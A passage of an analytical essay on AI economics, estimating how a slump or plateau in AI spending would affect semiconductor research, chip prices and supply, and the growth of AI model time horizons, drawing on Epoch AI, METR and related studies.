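An expensive factory can be a good investment. In a 2003 article that Gwern quotes, the analyst Hutcheson of VLSI Research pointed out that new factories cost about the same as in the late 1990s but were more productive. The article concludes that a $100 billion factory would make sense if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut a $10 billion competitor's. This is correct, but the owner would have to raise the $100 billion, then find buyers for an enormous number of chips.

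Suppose a new process costs $10 billion to develop and $30 billion to put into a factory, and each dollar of sales leaves 50 cents after wages, materials and power. The manufacturer must then sell $80 billion of chips over the life of the process to recover its $40 billion, even if it pays nothing for capital. If the market is worth $120 billion over that period, one manufacturer can make a profit, but two that split it equally would each sell $60 billion and lose money. Rising fixed costs therefore reduce the number of manufacturers even when demand is growing.

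In 2017 the chief executive of GlobalFoundries, then one of the few companies that made advanced chips for others, estimated that a factory for the 7-nanometre generation would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and one for the 5-nanometre generation $14 billion to $18 billion. The company's revenue was about $6 billion a year. In August 2018 it stopped work on its 7-nanometre process and gave up competing to make the most advanced chips, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Its customer AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. Chips kept improving because TSMC was large enough to pay for the next generation, so GlobalFoundries' exit is weak evidence of what would happen if demand fell for all three remaining companies.

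The same arithmetic shows how a fall in AI sales could delay a whole generation. If AI accounts for 40% of the $120 billion market and AI sales halve, the market shrinks to $96 billion and a single manufacturer still makes a profit. If the market starts at only $90 billion, it shrinks to $72 billion, and a cautious manufacturer will wait. The wait would last about a year if the market grows at 15% a year. Unlike in the smooth research equation, a small drop in demand can therefore delay a generation substantially or not at all, depending on how close the market is to the minimum.

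### If chip spending levels off after 2028

Some forecasters expect spending on AI to stop growing around 2028, when a single training system might cost more than $100 billion and few companies could afford a larger one. They disagree about how this would affect chips. The most pessimistic argue that steady improvement needs ever larger research budgets, so if the industry's total sales level off, so will its research budgets, and gains in efficiency will drop to nearly zero.

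This argument has two weaknesses. First, research can keep growing for years after sales stop growing, because it takes a small share of revenue. Nvidia could double its research budget by returning about a quarter less to its shareholders, and TSMC and ASML both spend a smaller share of sales on research than they did recently. Second, if research did level off, growth in transistors per chip would slow from 35% to 21% a year over a decade, according to the model based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates. The pessimists are right that progress would slow, but it would fall to "nearly zero" only if chip improvements got harder much faster than they have so far.

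Others in this debate trust the long trend, because chips kept improving for decades even though people struggled to name the technology that would keep the trend going. When one source of progress weakened, engineers found another, such as better ways of packaging several chips together. The buyers also changed, from the military to owners of personal computers and then of phones. This history is a good reason to distrust a forecast that progress must stop because one technique has run out. It is much weaker evidence that progress would survive a lasting fall in spending, because the industry's research effort kept growing over the same decades.

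Sales of phone chips could fill part of the gap. At the latest quarter's rate, TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips is about $39 billion a year, nearly five times what it spent on research in 2025. TSMC keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after production costs, so phone chips alone could pay for its present research. They could not also cover capital expenditure of more than $60 billion a year, but TSMC would need far fewer new factories if AI stopped growing. If Kumar is right that customers outside AI won't pay more for better chips, phone makers would use older processes for longer, and new generations would arrive less often.

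Phone sales would do less for the design of AI processors than for shrinking transistors. By one estimate, smaller transistors have raised the computation per unit of chip area by about 25% a year, and Nvidia's design work has added about 10%. If that is roughly correct, other markets help pay for the larger improvement, which comes from transistors, while the design work depends mostly on AI.

Another reason for optimism is that most results of the boom between 2022 and 2030 are still to come, which the schedules for A14 and High-NA support. Process research that companies pay for in 2026 will mostly reach customers around 2030 or later, so a plateau that began in 2029 might not be visible in the chips on sale until the mid-2030s. But these results depend on someone finishing the programmes that the boom has started. The 450 mm project also began with generous funding, and its backers dropped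 it before it produced anything.

Lower profit margins could make chips cheaper too. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve. Progress at the recent rate of 49% a year achieves the same in less than two years. The gain from lower margins would come only once, and the lower profits would leave Nvidia less to spend on research.

### If AI chip sales fell by half

A lasting fall of 50% sounds catastrophic, but Nvidia's sales have grown so fast that it would take the company back only about a year. The money that would remain for research depends on several assumptions:

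- Nvidia spends $29 billion a year on research (four times the estimate for the latest quarter), and AI accounts for 93% of its sales.
- TSMC spends $8 billion, as it did in 2025, and AI accounts for 40% of its sales.
- The three memory makers each spend as much as Micron did in its 2025 financial year, or $11 billion in total. AI also accounts for 40% of their sales.
- ASML spends €5 billion, or about $6 billion at $1.15 to the euro. Its sales of new machines halve, while its income from service and upgrades doesn't change.
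- Sales to other customers stay the same, and nobody else increases research to compensate.

The last two columns show research spending if companies cut it by the same percentage that their sales fall, and if they cut it by half that percentage.

| Company | Research now | Fall in sales | Research after full cuts | Research after half cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $29 billion | 46% | $15.5 billion | $22.3 billion |
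| TSMC | $8 billion | 20% | $6.4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Memory makers | $11 billion | 20% | $8.8 billion | $9.9 billion |
| ASML | $6 billion | 36% | $3.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Total | $54 billion | | $34.5 billion | $44.3 billion |

Between 64% and 82% of the research money would remain. If managers held research steady, as Micron did in its slump, all of it would remain. Nvidia's past suggests a figure near the bottom of that 64% to 82% range. A year earlier, when its sales were half as large, its operating expenses were $5.8 billion a quarter, or 63% of their present level.

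The result doesn't depend much on AI's share of TSMC's and the memory makers' sales, which is uncertain. Total research spending after full cuts would be $36.4 billion if the share were 20%, and $31.8 billion if it were 68%. Most of the loss comes from Nvidia, because it has the largest research budget and the fewest customers outside AI.

TSMC, ASML and the memory makers do most of the research here that makes transistors smaller, and they would keep between 76% and 88% of their budgets. In the research model, transistors per chip rise 8- to 11-fold over ten years if research is permanently cut by 12% to 24%, compared with 14-fold if it stays at its present level.

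The assumption about memory is probably too mild. Memory prices can collapse when supply only slightly exceeds demand, so the memory makers' sales could fall by far more than 20%. Long contracts with Nvidia would limit the fall only if Nvidia could keep paying.

If AI spending slowed, factory building would suffer more than research. The analyst Zavier Wong told the news agency AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel a slowdown in spending by the biggest AI buyers, The Straits Times reported. If TSMC's factories were full and its orders fell by 20%, then grew by 10% a year, it would take more than two years to fill them again. TSMC would still need to equip some of them for new processes, but it would have little reason to build more, and the newest chips could remain scarce even if the research behind them finished on time.

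## What the AI boom has done to chip performance and prices

Measurements so far show no clear acceleration in chip progress since late 2022, despite the enormous rise in AI spending. If a fall in spending would slow progress, this rise should have sped it up. The amount of computation buyers get for their money still grows at roughly the same pace as before the boom, but chip designers now concentrate more on what AI companies want.

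### The trend before and after 2022

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) describes the period before the boom. It covers 47 chips used for AI since 2010 and measures performance by operations on 32-bit numbers, then the usual level of precision. Performance doubled every 2.3 years and performance per watt every 3 years. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, which is growth of 39% a year, with a plausible range of 27% to 54%.

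Epoch AI estimates 49% annual growth since 2023, with a range of 36% to 66%. This range overlaps so much with the older estimate's that the difference could easily be chance. The methods also differ. The newer estimate gives more weight to chips that sell well, and it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

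We can use a single method to compare three Nvidia chips: the P100 of 2016, the H100 of 2022 and the GB300 of 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, computation per dollar rose about 13-fold from the P100 to the H100, or 53% a year, and 2.9-fold from the H100 to the GB300, or 42% a year. Changing the dates by a few months turns this slowdown into a speed-up, because the later rate is 60% if we count from early 2023, when H100 sales were taking off, to the second quarter of 2025, when the GB300 first appears in the sales data.

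Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) provide the longest series in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers 102 Nvidia chips from 2007 to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew 62% a year and launch prices 15%, so speed per dollar grew 41%. They name AI's demand for computation as the main driver, but they fitted one growth rate to the whole period and did not test whether it changed in 2022. The table below splits the period at the H100. Its last three rows combine the paper's data with published specifications of the H100.

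| Annual growth | Before the boom | Since |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips: computation per dollar | 39% (2010–2023) | 49% (2023–2025) |
| Nvidia's leading chip: computation per dollar | 53% (2016–2022) | 42% (2022–2025) |
| Nvidia's leading chip: 16-bit speed | 70% (2007–2022) | 31% (2022–2025) |
| Nvidia's leading chip: 16-bit speed per watt | 55% (2007–2022) | 13% (2022–2025) |
| Nvidia's leading chip: memory bandwidth | 29% (2007–2022) | 32% (2022–2025) |

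Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can fetch numbers from its memory. The two rows on 16-bit speed understate recent progress because Nvidia has focused on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The earlier rates in those rows also include a large gain that Nvidia could make only once.

### Where the gains came from

AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores, which do many of these multiplications at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first version carried out 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core.

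Epoch AI's 2023 figures can be used to estimate how much each improvement contributed. The number of transistors on an AI chip grew about 27% a year and ordinary 32-bit speed grew 35%, which leaves about 6% a year for better use of each transistor. The H100 is 7 times as fast with tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 15 times if it also uses 16-bit numbers and 30 times with 8-bit numbers. The gains over the eight years to 2022 were roughly as follows.

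| Source of the gain | Increase in speed |
|---|---|
| More transistors, mostly through higher density | 6.8-fold |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 1.6-fold |
| Tensor cores | 7-fold |
| 16-bit numbers | 2.1-fold |
| 8-bit numbers | 2-fold |
| All together | More than 300-fold |

Because these factors multiply, transistors and tensor cores each account for about a third of the gain, and shorter numbers for a quarter. The H100 gained unusually much, since the average chip gained only 13-fold from tensor cores and 8-bit numbers together. The H100's tensor cores also shorten 32-bit numbers slightly, so some of the 7-fold gain comes from lower precision.

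Shorter number formats can't provide such gains for much longer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. The change in formats is also a reason to distrust Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, often called Huang's law after the company's chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the claim compares 16-bit speed on the old chip with 4-bit speed on the new one and assumes that the new chip can skip many zeros. Together, those two differences account for a factor of about eight.

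Since 2022, much of the improvement has come from packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product. Lithography machines can't print a piece larger than 858 square millimetres, and the H100 was close to that limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, joins two large pieces. The leading chip's 16-bit speed rose 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025, and doubling the silicon could explain nearly all of that. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) likewise finds that each new manufacturing process brings smaller gains, while packaging allows larger chips and faster connections to memory.

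Faster memory lets a chip spend less time waiting for data, though it does not raise the chip's maximum speed. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and has a very wide connection to it. This immediately more than doubled the memory bandwidth of its best data-centre chip.

### Which gains followed the money

Nvidia introduced tensor cores, the largest improvement made specifically for AI, five years before the boom. It was clearly responding to interest in AI, but it did not need hundreds of billions of dollars of AI spending to do so. The boom may have paid for better versions, but the gain from introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain.

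Nvidia's faster product cycle is more likely to be an effect of the boom. The company released new generations of its leading data-centre chips in 2020, 2022 and 2024, then Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. More customers make it worthwhile to pay for more designs. But releasing chips twice as often doesn't speed up progress if each new chip improves half as much. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, provides about a third more computation per dollar than its Blackwell predecessor, the GB200. That is less than the average gain for a year. Customers got the improvement sooner than they would have under the old schedule, but there is no sign yet that the shorter cycle has raised the long-run rate of improvement.

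Blackwell Ultra also shows how demand can change which capabilities improve. Its leading chip, the B300, is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic than the B200 of the year before. But it performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, up from 9,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and Del Sozzo and colleagues, and it has 270 gigabytes of memory, up from 192. Nvidia cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for precise simulations. A rival chip that AMD released in the same year is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. Some of the progress for AI users thus came from serving other customers less well, much as high energy prices can draw inventors away from other fields.

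Memory bandwidth is the best evidence of a real acceleration. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it rose 11-fold from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, or about 49% a year, compared with 29% before the boom. Wing is a venture capital firm with an interest in the industry, but anyone can check the ratio against Nvidia's specifications. AI companies have a strong reason to pay for bandwidth, because a chip must read a model's active parameters from memory for every piece of text it generates. Bandwidth mattered less to users of the older chips, who mostly trained models, because training reuses each number many times after fetching it.

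Epoch AI's *AI chips* also shows the shift towards running models. It reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Part of the gain in bandwidth comes from fitting more memory to each chip, which customers pay for, so better technology doesn't explain all of it.

### When supply cannot keep up

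Higher spending on chips doesn't immediately increase their supply. In its sales estimates, Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers need 12 weeks to make the processor and 8 weeks for its packaging and memory. Those times apply when factories have room for the order. When factories are full, manufacturers must first build new ones, which takes years, and meanwhile customers bid up the price of the available chips.

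The scarcest input limits the supply of computing power, so a calculator from a Stanford course has that supply grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input: chips, memory, energy or networks. If manufacturers can make 60% more processors but only 30% more memory, they can sell only 30% more finished AI chips, and spending more on processors would not raise that figure.

High-bandwidth memory was probably the tightest limit in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. An executive at Micron said the gap between demand and supply was the largest he had seen in 25 years. The AI boom also made memory more expensive for makers of phones, cars and game consoles, so some of them got less for their money. In October 2026, Samsung forecast a huge rise in profit, which suggests that the shortage had not ended, since better technology alone could hardly explain such a rise.

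*The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, a 2026 article, says the shortage has spread to the ordinary processors that AI data centres also need. Manufacturers are expanding more cautiously than the cloud companies they supply. Nvidia has reportedly bought most of its memory for 2026 and part of 2027 in advance, so smaller buyers have to compete for what is left.

AI chip output is still growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. Prices can rise anyway if demand grows even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will make the best AI models more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones.

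A shortage of electricity can also raise the price of efficient chips. A B300 uses up to 1,100 watts and an H100 about 700. A site with 110 megawatts for its chips can run 100,000 B300s or 157,000 H100s, and the B300s would do 45% more 16-bit arithmetic in total. An owner who can't get more power may pay a high price for the extra computation, even if older chips could do the same computation for less money.

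### A better chip that is no better value

A hypothetical example shows how a shortage can hide technical progress and how a slump can look like it. A new chip is twice as fast as the old one and costs slightly more to make. Value is measured in billions of operations per second per dollar.

| | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Production cost | Price | Value at the price paid | Value at production cost |
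|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip before the shortage | 1,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | 40 | 100 |
| New chip in the shortage | 2,000 | $12,500 | $50,000 | 40 | 160 |
| New chip in a slump | 2,000 | $12,500 | $20,000 | 100 | 160 |

Engineers have improved the technology by 60%, but buyers in the shortage get no more computation per dollar because the seller has raised its margin from 60% to 75% of the price. In the slump, buyers get 2.5 times as much computation per dollar without further improvements to the technology.

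The real market has similar cases. The most expensive chip in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data cost $55,000 at launch and offered at most 41 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar, while the highest figure in the data was 50 billion. The expensive chip may be worth its price for its memory or 4-bit speed, but not for 16-bit arithmetic.

The H20, which Nvidia sold in China under American export rules, is a more extreme case. It offered only about a third as much computation per dollar as the H100, but buyers could not legally get Nvidia's better chips, and Epoch AI estimates that they spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025.

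Profit margins also distort comparisons between companies. Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU v6e, but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300. On that basis, the TPU offers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. If the GB300 costs about a quarter of its price to make, as Nvidia's products do on average, it offers more computation per dollar than the TPU when both are measured at production cost.

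### What a slump would do to prices

In a slump, Nvidia and the memory makers would probably have to accept lower margins. They would also have to compete with their own used products. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Bankrupt data centres would therefore be selling a lot of nearly new hardware. A lender that has repossessed a chip will take any reasonable offer, even if it is less than the chip cost to make.

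Chip rents could fall further than purchase prices. If a chip costs $40,000 and its owner wants to recover that over four years, or about 35,000 hours, the rent must cover $1.14 an hour for the chip and perhaps 20 cents for electricity and upkeep. If demand collapses, the owner is better off accepting 25 cents an hour than leaving the chip idle, because the chip is already paid for. The customer would then pay more than 80% less for computation on the same chip.

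Such prices would not last, because nobody would buy new chips to rent out at 25 cents an hour and the old ones would gradually fail. Cheap computation in the first years of a slump could also discourage the development of better chips, since new designs would have to compete with used hardware at liquidation prices.

### How to tell cheaper chips from better ones

Tracking the price of one chip over time helps show whether gains in value come from new chips or from price cuts. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 became about 25% better value from early 2023 to the end of 2025 because its inflation-adjusted price fell, while the average value of all AI chips improved 2.5-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from new chips. If the average improved mainly because existing chips got cheaper, shrinking margins would be the cause. Price tracking should include used chips, since an index of new sales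 would miss the largest discounts.

Physical measurements provide another check, because a price cut doesn't change how many operations a chip performs per watt or per square millimetre of silicon. These comparisons need to use the same number format, since a move from 8 to 4 bits can look like a doubling of speed. If computation per dollar jumped in a slump while these measures stalled and manufacturers postponed new generations of chips, technical progress would have slowed despite the lower prices.

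The prices of AI services are a much poorer guide to progress in chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Chips improving by 49% a year can explain only a small part of that fall. The rest has to come from better algorithms and changes in what companies charge.

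### Results that have yet to arrive

The boom is too recent for these trends to show whether money speeds up progress. Nvidia launched the H100 before the boom began. Chips take years to design, so much of the work on Blackwell probably also came before the largest budgets. Rubin is the first generation that Nvidia could have designed mostly during the boom. Manufacturing research funded by the boom will take even longer to reach customers.

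A moderate acceleration would also be hard to detect. If growth in computation per dollar had risen from 40% to 50% a year at the start of 2023, chips at the end of 2025 would have provided only 23% more computation per dollar than on the old trend. Errors of that size in the price data are quite possible, because large buyers negotiate their prices privately and Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find a launch price for a third of the chips they studied.

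Spending could have had a large effect even if the trend were perfectly steady. Chip improvements keep getting harder to find, so the boom may have prevented a slowdown that would otherwise have begun around 2023.

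## How spending on compute drives model development

AI developers can improve their models by spending more on larger and longer training runs, experiments to find better training methods, and researchers. The first two require chips, and spending on chips has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of this money pays for answering customers' requests, which doesn't directly improve the next model.

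### Final runs and experiments

The training run that produces a finished model uses a small part of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90% went to testing new ideas and to models that were never released. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

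Experiments and researchers produce algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less computation. A common estimate is that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run next year would achieve as much as a run this year that used three times as much computation.

A developer that loses funding can protect its next model by cutting research for later ones. Suppose it has 100 units of research computing and uses 10 for the final training run and 90 for experiments. If its budget halves, it can double the final run to 20 units by cutting experiments to 30. The next model may look better than any before it, but the developer will have found fewer improvements for the model after that.

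### What would remain with a flat budget

The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI splits this growth into three parts.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The three increases multiply to only 3.6-fold, mainly because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Developers may also have used their chips about 10% more efficiently each year.

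The table doesn't separate the effects of spending and technology, because a faster chip usually costs more and a longer run uses the chips for longer. If a developer spent the same amount on every run, its training compute would grow only as fast as computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 and 35% a year over a longer period. At those rates, training compute would rise 2.5- to 3.3-fold over three years, compared with about 70-fold on the old trend. Bigger budgets therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the growth (measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply). The remaining quarter would also shrink if lower spending slowed chip improvement.

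Developers can't keep making runs longer either. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, and a developer wants the best possible model on a given date. A run that lasts T years has to start T years before that date, with older chips and methods, so its value is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is highest when T = 1/g. If computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 1.4 and the best run length is 8.6 months. An 18-month run that finished on the same day as a nine-month run would be worth about 30% less. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 2.7-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

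A slump would raise the limit on the length of training runs, because developers lose less by starting early when progress is slow. If chips stopped improving and algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the best run would last almost two and a half years. Developers could therefore make up for some of the lost funding by training for longer.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what slower growth in compute would do to a model's time horizon. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E experimental compute and A the efficiency of algorithms. Their model has two equations:

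Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = a × E^λ × A^(−β)

In the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as a larger training run. The second is the research equation that Bloom and colleagues' work on chips supports, but experimental compute is its only research input. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of experiments holds back progress and that extra researchers, human or artificial, would not help. They acknowledge that this assumption is disputable.

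In the steady state, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If each 1% increase in A × C raises the time horizon by γ%, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + λ/β × growth rate of E)

If developers also keep the same split between final runs and experiments, C and E both grow as fast as total research computing, and

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing

Halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute affects the time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through better algorithms.

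The result holds only if γ is constant. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Both trends were steady, as a constant γ implies. Whitfill and colleagues also tested this assumption on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone.

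One shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation in time horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, and larger models need more text to make good use of their size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. The estimated exponent γ is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

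The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it uses only two families, and most of their time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The fit also tests only the effect of larger training runs. A model in which algorithms improved without experiments would pass the same test if γ were constant.

### If compute growth halves

Suppose today's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of work, would take four doublings, or 28 months at the old pace. The table shows what happens if research computing instead grows only half as fast, using an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

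| What algorithmic progress depends on | Fall in the growth of time horizons | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 50% | 56 months |
| Experiments and human researchers, with hiring unchanged | 45% | 51 months |
| Neither | 26% | 38 months |

The middle row uses a check by Whitfill and colleagues, who added researchers to the model. In the last row, slower compute growth affects only the size of training runs. The assumption about experiments therefore accounts for almost two-thirds of the delay in the first row.

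Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more. If the same model has a time horizon of only 2 hours at 80% reliability, that horizon must double more than six times to reach 160 hours. Halving compute growth then delays the milestone by about 44 months instead of 28.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projection, reported in September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. They also tried a version in which extra compute brings gradually smaller gains, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. In that version, the delay for a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

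In the same model, if spending stayed flat and computation per dollar improved 40% a year, time horizons would eventually double about every two years instead of every seven months. The slowdown would take a while because algorithms would at first keep improving quickly. With λ at 1, the time horizon would grow about fourfold in the first three years of flat spending, compared with 35-fold on the old trend.

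### Faster progress since 2024

METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. It later corrected its method, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for time horizons at 80% reliability. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption of a constant rate no longer fits well.

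The model could still be right if compute growth had also sped up. For time horizons to double every four months, research compute would have to grow about eightfold a year. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending grows three- to fourfold a year and each dollar buys 49% more compute each year, their compute grows about 4.5- to sixfold a year. That is faster than before and would explain between a third and two-thirds of the acceleration. The estimate is rough because the spending includes compute for customers.

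New training methods probably explain part of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before they answer was equivalent to using as much as ten times more computation in the first stage of training. With γ at 0.45, a tenfold gain would lengthen time horizons 2.8-fold. Such a jump could look like a faster trend for a year or two and then end.

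The forecast of 2033 now looks too late. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would grow from 16 hours to a month in about two years, by early 2028, which is about when compute growth was expected to start slowing.

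In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2-fold a year, but it now reports threefold annual growth in the company's spending. If OpenAI has also enlarged its plans for the rest of the decade, the slowdown would start later or be milder. Leading developers have not yet gone through a fall in compute growth, so its effects are untested.

### Algorithms that only help large models

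Less compute could slow algorithmic progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they needed, because some improvements help mainly large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation less than 10-fold, or less than 100-fold when combined with other researchers' estimates for the ones they couldn't test.

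They then trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and only 1/29 to reach a higher level.

If this trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute as training runs grow. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from developers applying these two old ideas with ever larger budgets.

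Researchers with limited compute could also miss good ideas. If a new method improves results only in large runs, those who can afford only small runs may reject it.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it extrapolates from very small models to training runs many thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that more careful tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examined data on past models and found that algorithms whose advantage grows with scale contributed negligibly. But newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and size in such data, just as it is hard to separate those of time and experience in manufacturing data.

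Algorithms have also improved a lot at modest scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but tiny by current standards.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why scale might matter. Let A be the quality of algorithms, T training compute and C the model's capability, and suppose that

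C = min(A, T) × T

If algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If budgets stopped growing for a long time, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. The harm to algorithmic progress might therefore be greatest in the first years of a slump, before research changed direction.

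### AI systems that do the research

The main objection to Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is that AI systems could keep improving models without more chips. Better algorithms let a developer run more capable AI systems as researchers, or more copies of them, on the hardware it already has. Those systems then improve the algorithms again. If this loop were strong enough, progress could continue or speed up while spending stayed flat.

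Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much better models would have to raise research effort for progress to accelerate without outside help. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To gain one point on the index, a developer needs about 15% more training compute or algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. So if a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15%, it leads to a further gain of more than one point, and progress accelerates.

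One estimate of the actual increase in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit for engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of about 9% per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points.

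At 9%, each point gained leads to a little more than half a point of further progress, so the further gains shrink and eventually die out. In the long run, they would turn a 10-point increase in the score from extra training compute into an increase of about 23 points. At this strength, AI research makes spending on compute more productive but doesn't replace it.

The estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, and engineers' work is only one input to research. But recent models may help much more than average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold.

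Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. The last two figures show that researchers find these systems useful, but also that the systems need a lot of chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, the systems would compete for them with the experiments they were meant to run.

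Tests of what AI systems achieve alone are less encouraging. METR had them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while human contributors kept finding more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did real tasks and fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's work differs from developing models, so that test is weaker evidence about the loop.

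### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even excellent AI researchers might not help much if they have to wait for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If developers can easily replace researchers with computation, they should have used far more computation per researcher as a result.

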